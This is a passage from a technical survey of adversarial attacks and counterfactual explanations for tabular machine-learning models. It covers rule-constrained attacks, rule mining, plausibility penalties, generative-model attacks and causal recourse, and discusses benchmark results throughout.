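The search therefore needs to account for the rules as it runs. Simonetto and colleagues convert each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows as the record gets further from obeying it.

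| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), with τ a tiny positive number |
| a = b | absolute value of a − b |
| a is one of several listed values | distance from a to the nearest listed value |
| A and B both hold | penalty for A plus penalty for B |
| A or B holds | the smaller of the two penalties |

For the rule that a hostname can't be longer than its address, a 30-character hostname in a 25-character address has a penalty of 5, and a 20-character hostname has none. Their constrained version of PGD, C-PGD, looks for the change that maximises

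model's error on x' − sum of the penalties for x'

Some penalties are awkward to combine with gradients. For those rules, C-PGD repairs the record directly after each step.

A penalty discourages the search from breaking a rule but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the two thermometers from the earlier example must agree, the penalty is the difference between their readings, and the attack is trying to raise the score of the fragile model, 8x₁ − 6x₂ − 12. If x₁ is one degree above x₂, raising x₂ by a degree reduces the penalty by one but lowers the score by six, so the penalty needs a weight of more than 6 to make the readings agree. If the weight is very large, the search mostly reduces the penalty and makes little progress against the model. On the loan data, 62% of C-PGD's results obeyed the rules and 22% changed the decision, but only 9.85% did both. On the traffic data, which has 360 relations,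 none did both.

### Adding evolutionary search

The same paper introduced a slower method, MoEvA2, that uses no gradients. It starts with many copies of the original record, which already obeys every rule, and tries to lower three quantities: the score for the class the attacker wants to escape, the distance from the original and the total penalty. In each generation it mixes and mutates the copies, then favours those that no other copy beats on all three. Against the neural networks it succeeded on 97.5% of the loan records and all the traffic records. Because it needs only the model's scores, it also works on random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no useful gradient. Its success rate on random forests ranged from 5% to 42% across four datasets.

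*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) combines gradient search and evolutionary search in an attack called CAA. CAA first runs CAPGD, an improved gradient search. CAPGD starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, and it halves its step size when progress stalls. After every step, it recalculates any column that a rule defines exactly. For instance, if the amount of a loan has changed, CAPGD calculates the new instalment from the formula, so it doesn't have to trade off a penalty for breaking that rule against the attack's score. If CAPGD fails on a record, CAA runs the evolutionary search on it.

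The test covered four datasets and five neural network designs. The table gives the range of accuracy across the designs, measured only on the records an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses or rejected loans. An altered record that broke a rule counted as a failed attack.

| Dataset | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 92.5–94.4% | 10.9–72.6% | 8.9–58.0% |
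| Loans | 66.4–69.5% | 0.2–55.5% | 0.0–53.6% |
| Intensive-care patients | 72.3–79.7% | 10.2–65.1% | 5.3–63.8% |
| Network traffic | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% |

CAA matched or beat every other attack in 19 of the 20 combinations. It was also up to five times faster than the evolutionary search alone, because CAPGD dealt with the easy records in seconds.

In the traffic results, all five models look perfectly robust when judged by CAPGD alone, but the evolutionary search cut one model's accuracy from 96% to zero. With ten times as many search steps, it cut two more to zero, while the other two held out. So when an attack fails under strict rules, the rules may be protecting the model, or the attack may be too weak to find the legal examples that exist.

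A defender can exploit this difficulty by adding rules. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues proposed giving the model extra columns calculated from existing ones. Every genuine record satisfies the new relations, while an attacker who doesn't know about them will probably break them. The researchers found this method as effective as adversarial training. The protection depends on secrecy, though, because an attacker who learns the formula can add it to the rules the attack follows.

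### Mining rules and projecting onto them

CAA needs a list of rules, and in both papers the researchers wrote it themselves. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) instead learned the rules from data, using an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. The algorithm starts with every rule of a given form and deletes each one that some record breaks. For two yes-or-no columns, a and b, there are four possible rules: "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". Suppose some records have "no" in both columns, which breaks the first rule, and the rest have "yes" in both, which breaks the last. The algorithm keeps the other two rules, which together require a and b to be equal.

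Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of the adversarial examples in their tests on phishing and network data broke the learned rules. They used a solver to move these examples to permitted values, which in one experiment raised the model's accuracy by 34%. They concluded that data with strict rules is naturally harder to attack than images.

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *CaFA*. Their attack succeeded on 87.6% of records with the same kind of rules on the same phishing dataset. Sheatsley and colleagues had reported 60% because their attack was weaker.

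CaFA usually uses denial constraints, which it mines from the training data. It accepts a rule even if up to 1% of the records break it, because otherwise a single malformed record could cause a useful rule to be rejected. It then ranks the rules by how short they are, how much support they have in the data and how rarely they are violated, and keeps about 5,000.

CaFA first runs a version of PGD built for tables, which changes each number in steps proportional to its column's range, rounds whole numbers and changes a category only by replacing it with another. It repeats the run many times, each time freezing the feature that contributed least, so that few features end up changed. A solver then adjusts the result to satisfy the mined rules. It keeps most features at the values the attack gave them and frees a few to change, starting with those that the rules restrict least. A binary search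 finds the smallest number of features it can free, because keeping more of the attack's values makes the record more likely to still fool the model.

The table shows the share of records for which each attack fooled a basic neural network while obeying the mined rules. "Bank" contains marketing campaign records, and "Adult" contains census records.

| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
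| PGD, then solver | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
| C-PGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| MoEvA2 | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| CaFA without projection | 47.4% | 16.0% | 20.4% |
| CaFA | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |

Even without projection, CaFA's results obey the rules fairly often, because changing two or three features disturbs fewer relations than changing ten. On the phishing data, projection raised the share of results that obeyed the rules from 50% to 93%, but lowered the share that fooled the model from 94% to 64%.

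CaFA's lead may be partly due to the rival attacks' settings. Ben-Tov and colleagues gave C-PGD's penalty a weight of only 0.1. C-PGD then fooled the model on nearly every record but rarely obeyed the rules, much like the thermometer attack with its underweighted penalty. They say, however, that they chose settings to maximise each attack's success within the rules. CaFA's figures can't be compared with those for CAA, which had to satisfy different rules on different data.

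*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses CaFA as the test for the tabular part of its comparison. *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees* (Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud, 2025) combines attacks with rules in another way. It adds to existing attacks a procedure that applies the largest perturbation possible without breaking a rule.

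### Alternating between search and projection

CaFA fails on a record if the projected version no longer changes the decision, whereas Asael and colleagues send such a record back to the search and try again. The one-bedroom, one-bathroom Manhattan condo from the first section shows how this works. Its type and neighbourhood may not change. The size rule described there requires a property with more bedrooms and more bathrooms to have at least as much space, and a second rule allows no property in Manhattan more than four bedrooms.

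DiCE proposes three ways to raise the valuation above $1 million. The program projects each one onto the set of records that obey the rules, then reruns the model on the result.

| Round | DiCE proposes (bedrooms, bathrooms, square feet) | After projection | Above $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1,750 | 1, 1, 704 | No |
| 1 | 4, 1, 2,365 | unchanged | Yes |
| 1 | 6, 3, 4,103 | 4, 2, 3,075 | Yes |
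| 2 | a new proposal, starting from 1, 1, 704 | 1, 3, 1,568 | Yes |

The 1,750-square-foot proposal breaks the size rule because the data contain smaller condos with more bedrooms and more bathrooms. The smallest of these, in Brooklyn, has three bedrooms, two bathrooms and 704 square feet, so a condo with one bedroom and one bathroom may have at most 704 square feet. At that size, the model's valuation falls back below $1 million, so the program runs DiCE again from the 704-square-foot condo. After projection, one of the new proposals has three bathrooms, 1,568 square feet and a valuation above $1 million. The extra bathrooms raise the size limit because the rule now compares the condo only with those that have more than three bathrooms. One of those, on Staten Island, has exactly 1,568 square feet.

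The result is feasible under the two rules, but it is hardly more sensible than what it replaced. A single Brooklyn listing sets the maximum size for every one-bedroom, one-bathroom condo in New York, and one-bedroom flats rarely have three bathrooms. No rule on the list covers plausibility.

The new procedure removed every violation on all four datasets, but the trade-offs varied. "Diversity" measures how much the five counterfactuals for each record differ from one another. Tax is a synthetic dataset, and Census is a larger dataset related to Adult.

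| Dataset | DiCE answers that broke a rule | Change in distance | Change in diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 100% | up by less than 10% | down 1.7% |
| New York housing | 97.1% | down 36–45% | down 7% |
| Tax | 100% | up by less than 10% | down 0.6% |
| Census | 55.9% | up by as much as 31% | none |

The solver enforces the same rules that the test checks, so there could be no violations. The real findings are the drawbacks of enforcing the rules, which were measured on only ten records per dataset, with ten runs each. On the housing data, the projection could shorten the distances only because DiCE searches approximately and had changed the records more than necessary.

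The procedure took 1.1 to 10.5 times as long as DiCE. A straightforward use of the solver would have taken 18,871 seconds on the Census data. Asael and colleagues reduced this to 301 seconds by preparing the conditions once and reusing them, although the preparation took 6,168 seconds. Their alternative, which took 334 seconds and needed no preparation, drops stored records that can't conflict with the one at hand. For example, if a condo has to stay a condo, the size rule never compares it with a house.

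No method is likely to make projection fast in every case. Asael and colleagues prove that deciding whether any record can satisfy a given set of rules is NP-hard, so a method that was efficient on every input would also yield efficient methods for many problems that have no known ones. The proof translates a classic logic problem into rules. A condition such as "a or b or not c" becomes a rule against the one combination that makes it false, a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, so any record that obeys all the rules also solves the logic problem. In practice the original record already obeys the rules, so at least one legal record exists, but finding the one nearest to a given proposal is still hard in general.

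Some methods use no explicit rules and instead keep their answers close to the data. Asael and colleagues tried four of these methods, two of them based on generative models, on ten Adult records. The methods found answers for between three and ten of the records. Every answer with proper types and categories broke at least one rule, and the average was between 3.5 and 4.1 broken rules. This is good evidence that answers can resemble the data and still break rules mined from it, but the evidence that the answers were unrealistic is weaker, because Asael and colleagues do not report how often genuine new records break the same rules.

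### Discounting unrealistic examples

Another option is to let an attack break the rules and then give its results less weight. AURORA, a testing tool that Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, does this with a distance D between original and altered records. D combines the straight-line distance for scaled numerical columns with the number of one-hot entries that differ. A threshold T marks the largest distance that still counts as realistic. It allows 2 for each categorical column, since a switch from one category to another changes two entries, and adds the absolute value of each numerical column's median. AURORA then multiplies the attack's success rate by a weight that depends on the excess, x = D − T:

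- If x is zero or less, the weight is 1.
- If x is between 0 and T, the weight is 1 − 0.9x/T.
- If x is greater than T, the weight is T / (20(x − T/2)).

Silva and colleagues tested a model that detects intrusions from four features of network traffic. An attack designed for images changed the model's answer for 81.8% of 1,000 records, but it put numbers as large as 247,739 in one-hot columns. With D = 147.22 and T = 4.03, the attack's weight is about 0.0014, which reduces its success rate to an adjusted 0.12%. A version of the attack that restored valid categories at the end changed 42.9% of the answers and kept its full weight.

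The adjustment removes false alarms, but it doesn't find the realistic attacks that the search missed. AURORA also combines its measures into a robustness score out of 100. Judged by the strongest attacks, the model scored 73 against the unconstrained set and 13 against the set that respected types and categories. Silva and colleagues warn that a tester who ran only the unconstrained attacks could mistake this model for a robust one.

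The threshold is also loose enough to allow the category to change in every categorical column at once. AURORA adds a penalty for malformed categories only after the distance has passed the threshold, so a malformed record that stays close to the original keeps its full weight. Silva and colleagues leave relations between columns to future work, so an altered record could combine UDP with a connection state that only TCP has and still count as realistic.

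### Where the rules come from

All these methods depend on the quality of their rules. In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 14 studies wrote relations by hand and five extracted them automatically. Sheatsley and colleagues argue that experts can't be expected to list every relation in a technical field, because these may run through several layers of abstraction. Experts can also mistake a feature of their dataset for a fact about the world. The limit of four bedrooms in Manhattan, for example, comes from listings that include no larger homes there, although Manhattan has some. The paper with this limit also gives an example of a rule for the borough that allows up to nine.

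Rules mined from data systematically forbid some records that are possible. Valiant's algorithm concluded that a and b must be equal because it saw only two records. If a record with a but not b is possible but rare, a small sample may not contain one, and the algorithm will forbid it. Sheatsley and colleagues prove that a set of learned rules that rejects every impossible record ends up memorising the training data, and can accept new genuine records only if it becomes more permissive.

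Ben-Tov and colleagues measured this trade-off on the bank data. They checked how many genuine records held out from the mining obeyed the mined rules. They also altered records to break a relation known to hold, and counted how many of these violated the rules.

| Number of mined conditions | Genuine records that obey them | Broken records they catch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
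| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Their attacks used the middle set, which rejects about one genuine bank record in nine and misses a quarter of the broken ones. The corresponding sets for the phishing and Adult data reject about 5% and 15% of genuine records. The standard used to judge the bank set is itself open to question. It consists of four relations that other researchers had identified in the bank data, one of which requires the education level of every client with an administrative job to be secondary. All the records in the data satisfy this relation, but some administrators have university degrees.

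A reported success rate therefore reflects the rules as much as the model. On the bank data, CaFA succeeded on about 78% of records under loose rules and about 30% under strict ones. Neither figure measures the model's true vulnerability, which depends on which records an attacker could produce in practice.

If a rule forbids something possible, a security test will miss real attacks and make the model look safer than it is, and an explanation will omit options that a refused applicant could have taken. If a rule is missing, the security test will count attacks that nobody could carry out, and the applicant may get impossible advice. Asael and colleagues point out that an overly specific set of mined rules only narrows the choice and never admits an invalid answer, but missing rules can still let invalid answers through. Mining the Census data produced 2,566 rules, of which they enforced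 a random sample of 200 to keep the computation manageable.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested their mined rules on real objects, by trying to alter 11 phishing websites by hand to match the attacks' output. In one case, CaFA's output required an address one character longer with one digit fewer, and an email function added to the page. The researchers put the function in code that never runs, and the site looked the same and escaped detection. At best they managed this for about 55% of the sites. The mined rules gave no improvement over simply changing as few features as possible. They included the fact that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but not subtler relations between the proportions of different kinds of links on a page.

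## Keeping the changed input close to real data

A record can obey every rule and still look odd, like the one-bedroom condo with three bathrooms. Instead of writing more rules, one can penalise a changed input for being unlike the records in the data. The search then minimises

miss(x') + λ₁·d(x, x') + λ₂·u(x')

Here "miss" is again the gap between the model's output and the desired one, and u(x') measures how much x' differs from the data. As with the penalties for broken rules, a record unlike the data can still score best if it is close enough to the original.

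*FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives a practical reason to avoid such records. Models tend to be less reliable in regions with few cases, so a refused borrower who follows advice that moves them into one of these regions may get the loan and then default. Research on attacks has paid less attention to closeness to real data than to rules. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with feasibility and only 11 with plausibility. Two of those 11 just rounded whole-number features and kept values within fixed limits.

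### Neighbours and prototypes

The simplest choice for u is the average distance from x' to its k nearest records:

u(x') = (1/k) Σ d(x', xⱼ)

In the two-thermometer example, records lie all along the line of equal readings and the model accepts when x₁ is at least 6. The nearest accepted point to (5, 5) is (6, 5), which is 0.71 from the closest record, (5.5, 5.5). With k = 1 and a neighbour penalty weighted half as much as the distance from the original, the best accepted point is (6, 5.38). If the penalty is weighted at least as much as the distance, the best point is (6, 6). How realistic the answer is therefore depends on the chosen weight.

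*GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) combines a neighbour penalty with limits that users set, such as a rule that age may only increase. It rescales each neighbour's distance d to (d − d_min)/(d_max − d_min), where d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest of the k distances. As printed, this formula removes the information the penalty should measure, which is how far away the neighbours are. Neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3 give a penalty of 0.5, and so do neighbours at distances of 101, 102 and 103.

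Another approach builds the changed input from prototypes, which are typical records or patterns. Artelt and Hammer (2021), in *Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations*, write it as a mixture,

x' = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. For many standard models, a solver can find the best weights efficiently. Artelt and Hammer prove that the result is plausible if every possible mixture of the prototypes is plausible, but that condition is demanding. If the records lie on a circle, an equal mixture of two opposite ones lies in the empty centre.

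Neighbour penalties measure how close a counterfactual is to records in the data, so they can penalise a realistic person who resembles none of them. A 70-year-old medical student, for example, may have no close neighbour in a table of a few thousand students. The same problem can affect whole groups, such as black students, who are rare in the law-school data and whose records therefore probably lie farther apart than the rest. A counterfactual that keeps a black student's race could then receive a larger penalty than one that changes it to white. Neighbour penalties can also be too small, because with k = 1 a single mistyped record makes everything near it look plausible. A larger k reduces that problem but makes small groups look even less plausible.

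### Density estimates

A density p(x) describes how thickly the records lie around x. Artelt and Hammer use a definition from earlier research in which a plausible counterfactual is the closest x' that receives the desired class and satisfies

p(x'; y') ≥ δ

Here p is the density among records of the desired class y', and δ is the lowest density that still counts as plausible. If p were known exactly, every answer would lie where such records are reasonably common. In practice it has to be estimated from the data, for example with a kernel density estimator, which places a small hump over each record and adds the humps up:

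p̂(x) = (1/(N·hᵈ)) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

N is the number of records, d is the number of features, K is the kernel, which sets the shape of the hump, and h is the hump's width. If h is too small, the estimated density is too low between the records of ordinary people, and if h is too large, the estimate is too high in regions where there are no real people.

Estimating a density becomes much harder as features are added. If we divide the range of every feature into ten intervals, two features give 100 cells, but the 12 features in one version of the Adult census data give a trillion. That version has only about 30,000 records, so nearly all the cells are empty, including many that describe ordinary people.

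Assuming a simple shape for the density, such as a single Gaussian, only reduces the problem, because the covariance matrix for 86 features still has 3,741 separate entries to estimate. Artelt and Hammer note that the standard estimate of this matrix is unstable when there are many features, and use a method that favours setting weak relationships to zero. The threshold δ also has no natural value, so whoever sets it decides how unusual a person may be before the method excludes people like them.

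### Paths through dense regions

Even an answer that resembles many real people may be out of reach for the person who receives it. Poyiadzi and colleagues give the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double their salary, which may be hard without gaining new skills first. Their method, FACE, looks for a chain of real records that leads from the applicant to an accepted case in small steps. The length of a chain is

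Σ f(p̂(mᵢ))·‖xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁‖

where mᵢ is the midpoint of a step and f is a function that makes steps through sparse regions longer. In one test, f(p) was −log p. A step of length 1 then counts as 0.69 where the density is 0.5 and as 4.61 where it is 0.01, so a detour through the dense region can be more than six times as long and still be preferable. FACE works as follows:

1. It connects records that are close together, leaving out steps that the user forbids, such as becoming younger.
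2. It calculates the length of every connection with the formula above.
3. It selects as possible destinations the records that the model assigns to the desired class with enough confidence and that lie in a dense enough region.
4. It finds the shortest route to a destination with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for networks.

The destination is always a record in the data, so it can't be an impossible combination of values unless the data contain an error. However, there may be no route to such a record. On artificial data, connecting each point to its two nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.25 produced no counterfactual. Connecting four neighbours within 0.35 produced one the researchers judged good, and ten within 0.80 produced one they judged bad. They suggest starting with strict settings and relaxing them until a route appears. People with few similar records are therefore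 likely to get routes with larger gaps between records.

The other test turned handwritten zeros into eights through a series of intermediate images. Neither test involved records of people, and Poyiadzi and colleagues left it to future work to check whether the routes match real changes. A table usually shows different people at one moment, so a chain of similar records doesn't prove that anyone has moved along it. The method also requires a lot of computation for large tables. Checking every pair in 30,162 census records takes about 455 million comparisons, although using a random sample of the records would reduce this.

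### Searching inside a generative model

The latent code is the short list of numbers to which an autoencoder compresses a record, and the decoder is the part that rebuilds it. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), training also pushes the codes towards a bell-shaped distribution around zero, so that codes lying between those of real records should also decode to something sensible. A search can then change the code z' instead of the record:

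minimise miss(D(z')) + λ·d(x, D(z'))

D is the decoder. REVISE, a counterfactual method from 2019, works this way. A decoder trained on a limited sample may produce unrealistic records, so the search may return them too.

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack based on this principle. The attack encodes a record, adds a perturbation δ to the code, decodes the result and checks the model's answer. It then adjusts δ for up to 300 steps to lower the score of the correct class while keeping ‖δ‖² small. To count outliers, the researchers measured the Mahalanobis distance from each result's code to the codes of the training data. For a basic neural network, the table compares the attack with ordinary PGD, which changes the record directly.

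| Dataset | PGD: success | PGD: outliers | VAE attack: success | VAE attack: outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 95.8% | 78.2% | 51.0% | 16.5% |
| Phishing | 96.8% | 100% | 98.0% | 17.8% |
| German (credit) | 89.5% | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Electricity prices | 62.6% | 0% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Pen-written digits | 85.4% | 0.5% | 90.8% | 5.5% |
| Forest cover | 95.0% | 100% | 88.7% | 36.1% |

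The method worked best on the phishing data, where it succeeded about as often as PGD and produced far fewer outliers. On the electricity and digit data, PGD already produced almost no outliers, so the method could do little to make the examples more realistic. The generator was poor on the German credit data. With only 1,000 records, the autoencoder reconstructed just 74% of the categories correctly. Each record has 11 categorical features, so reconstruction alone changes about three of them on average.

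Searching among latent codes isn't enough to stay near the data, because a code can itself lie far from the codes of real records. When He and colleagues ran PGD on the codes of the Adult records, 79.4% of the results were outliers, slightly more than when PGD changed the records directly. Another latent attack, DeltaZ, fooled the network on 73.4% of the Adult records, with 31.9% outliers. It scored higher than the new attack (50.0% to 42.6%) on success rate multiplied by the share of non-outliers. This product equals the share of attacks that succeed without producing an outlier only if outliers are equally common among successful and failed attacks. Successful attacks may well need larger changes, which could make outliers more common among them.

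The outlier test also favours the latent attacks because it uses the same autoencoder whose latent space they search, so it misses any oddity that the encoder doesn't capture. The printed formula compares the distance with a threshold meant for the squared distance. For the 16-number codes used on three of the datasets, this sets the limit at 26.3 instead of 5.1. If the experiments used the printed formula, the true outlier rates are higher than reported.

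### The source of the 99% figure

In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) tested five generative models for tables on six datasets, each with 4 to 31 known rules. Up to 99% of the generated records broke the rules.

| Dataset | Lowest share of records that broke a rule | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 3.0% | 11.1% |
| Intensive-care patients | 78.2% | 99.9% |
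| Loans | 3.9% | 100% |
| Home-equity credit | 41.6% | 57.0% |
| Steel plates | 63.7% | 74.3% |
| News articles | 44.8% | 72.6% |

The 99% figure is close to the result for two generators, CTGAN and TVAE, on the intensive-care data, where 99.9% of their records broke a rule. One rule for that data is that a patient's highest haemoglobin level can't be below their lowest. TVAE is also a variational autoencoder, but only 3.0% of its records broke a rule on the phishing data. So 99% is near the top of a wide range, though more than half the records broke a rule in 16 of the 30 combinations of generator and dataset.

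A record counts as a violation if it breaks any rule, so long lists of rules produce high violation rates. If a generator broke each of 31 independent rules 10% of the time, about 96% of its records would break at least one. The generators also produced records from scratch. A search that makes a small change to a real record may break fewer rules, although Asael and colleagues found violations in such searches too.

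Stoian and colleagues removed the violations by adding a layer that repairs each record. The layer goes through the features in a fixed order, calculates the range the rules allow for each one given the features already settled, and moves any value outside that range to the nearest permitted one. For example, if x₁ must be at least x₂, and x₂ must be greater than 5, a layer with a margin of 0.1 changes (7, 3) to (7, 5.1). The layer added at most 0.27 seconds to the time needed to generate 1,000 records. It handles only linear inequalities, so it can't enforce the formula for a loan's instalment.

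*Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) extends the approach to sets of linear rules whose permitted region has gaps or dents. One such rule is "either the loan is below $5,000 or the term is over three years". Its constrained generators never produced data that broke a rule, while the unconstrained ones did.

The repair layer also helps attacks. Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning*, turned four tabular generators into attacks and counted a result as successful only if it obeyed the rules. Repairing the output raised the success rate in 38 of 48 cases, in one of them from 31% to 93%. The evolutionary search MoEvA2 still had the highest success rate in 9 of 12 comparisons with the best generator and two gradient attacks. On the intensive-care data, none of the generators raised the models' error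 rate above its level without an attack. The generators' main advantage is speed. After training, the best one produced its examples in less than 0.2 seconds.

### When a sensible explanation hides an absurd model

Suppose a bank's model has learned to approve people who own more pets. The smallest change that would get a rejected applicant approved might then be owning two more pets. If few approved applicants in the data have that many, a method that stays close to real data will recommend a higher income instead. A higher income may also change the decision, but recommending it hides the model's reliance on pet ownership, which is a reason to distrust the model.

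*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) expresses the conflict as two definitions. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from p(x | y'), the true distribution of inputs in the desired class. It is faithful if it could have come from p_θ(x | y'), the distribution that the model with parameters θ has learned for that class. The two definitions coincide only if the model has learned the true distribution.

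One example starts with a picture of a handwritten 9, which each method alters so that a network will classify it as a 7. The Wachter method's result was almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method that minimises the model's uncertainty produced something that looked like an adversarial example, and REVISE produced a fairly convincing 7. The network classified all three as 7s with very high confidence, so its outputs alone can't show which picture best represents what it has learned. REVISE's picture also partly reflects how a separate autoencoder represents a 7.

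Their own method, ECCCo, uses no second model of the data. It minimises

miss(x') + λ₁·d(x, x') + λ₂·E(x' | y') + λ₃·Ω(x')

The energy E is the negative of the model's raw score for the desired class, so an input has low energy if the model associates it strongly with that class.

The last term, Ω, penalises uncertainty and comes from conformal prediction, which sets some labelled records aside and uses the model to measure how badly the correct label fits each one. It then chooses a cut-off that, for example, 90% of those records meet. For a new input, it lists every label that meets the cut-off. A list with several labels means the model is uncertain, so Ω grows with the list's length.

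Altmeyer and colleagues tested faithfulness by starting from random inputs and repeatedly moving them towards lower energy while adding noise. The resulting samples approximate what the model has learned about the class. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from a counterfactual to these samples, and implausibility is its average distance to real records of the class. The table compares results on Californian housing data for a group of ordinary networks and a group of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as classify them. ECCCo+ restricts the search to the main directions in which the data vary.

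| Method | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness | Joint energy models: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo produced the most faithful counterfactuals but the least plausible ones, while REVISE produced plausible counterfactuals that were hardly more faithful than Wachter's. For the joint energy models, the conflict between faithfulness and plausibility nearly disappeared, and ECCCo+ was almost as plausible as REVISE. This supports the claim that ECCCo's counterfactuals look plausible only when the model has learned something sensible. The energy term improved faithfulness far more than the uncertainty term did. Removing the energy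 term raised unfaithfulness for the ordinary networks from 3.69 to 4.03, whereas removing the uncertainty term raised it only to 3.70.

The evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests. ECCCo has an advantage in the faithfulness test because it minimises the same energy that produces the test's samples. On handwritten digits, the differences were tiny, with an unfaithfulness of 0.243 for ECCCo and 0.248 for REVISE on a basic network. Average distance is also a crude measure of plausibility. If a class consists of two equally large, compact groups with empty space between them, a point halfway between the groups has about the same average distance as a point inside either one.

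Energy may also have no minimum. In the fragile thermometer model, the score 8x₁ − 6x₂ − 12 rises as the first reading goes up and the second goes down, so the energy falls without limit. ECCCo would therefore tend to recommend readings that move apart, which is absurd but shows what is wrong with the model. Only the other terms keep the search from going too far, and Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots unless its settings are tuned to prevent it. It also tends to change inputs more than Wachter's method does.

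Whether a plausible or a faithful answer is better depends on what the explanation is for. Someone checking a model before use needs to see where it behaves absurdly. An absurd recommendation is of little use to a refused borrower as advice, but the borrower could use it to contest the decision. Comparing the two kinds of answer is also useful, because a large gap between them suggests that the model has learned something odd.

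### Language models explaining their own decisions

One can ask a language model what would have changed its decision. Even a sensible-sounding reply explains the decision only if the change it describes would have made the model decide differently. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was true of replies from seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

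The researchers built three small datasets that contain every permitted combination of their features. In the income data, for instance, 80 ages and 24 levels of education give 1,920 possible people. They described each person in words and asked the model whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Because they had the model's answer for every person, they could find the smallest change that would reverse any decision. They then asked the model for a counterfactual and submitted it in a new conversation to see whether the decision changed.

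On the income data, an average of 97.14% of the counterfactuals were successful when the request didn't mention the size of the change. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the average fell to 36.30% because the models made changes too small to alter their own decisions.

Successful answers to the open request usually changed the input much more than necessary. On all three datasets, o3 succeeded every time, but its changes exceeded the smallest successful one by 16% of the greatest possible distance on the income data, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. Asked to change a house so that its predicted price would exceed $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house available in 46% of cases, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. A user can learn almost nothing from such an answer about where the model's prediction changes.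 Across all models and datasets, only 2.89% of the answers to the open request matched a smallest successful change, compared with 14.9% when the models were told to find one.

Inconsistent decisions don't explain the failures, because when Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its unsuccessful counterfactuals failed under every wording. Arithmetic also wasn't the main obstacle for the stronger models. The three reasoning models identified the closest of four candidates by Gower distance, which the study used to measure changes, in 98% to 100% of trials.

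A more likely cause is that the models did not predict their own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt to do so in 30 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 70B, and the model often wrote as if another system were making the decision. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.44% to 23.34%. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. But the datasets had only two to four features, and the researchers expect the task to be harder with more.

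## Accounting for cause and effect in recommended changes

A changed input can resemble many real records and still be bad advice, because changing one feature often changes others. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a team choosing where to plant rice to increase its yield. Suppose a model predicts a larger yield for a field that is 100 metres higher but equally warm. Such fields may well exist, but if the temperature falls by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, moving uphill also means planting somewhere colder, and the predicted yield may not rise.

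Density constraints and distances that allow for correlation can't account for cause and effect, because a correlation has no direction. In bank records, people with higher salaries usually have larger savings. A raise tends to increase a borrower's savings, but a gift of money from her parents increases her savings without affecting her salary.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model describes how each feature arises. It has one equation per feature, which calculates the feature from its direct causes and a background term for everything the table leaves out. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives the causal graph. Karimi and colleagues use a loan example with two equations:

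salary = U₁

savings = 0.3 × salary + U₂

An intervention sets a feature to a chosen value from outside. In the model, that value replaces the feature's equation, and the other equations stay the same. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how intervening differs from observing, using the example of a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone who finds the sprinkler running can infer something about the season, and so about how much rain has fallen, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about either.

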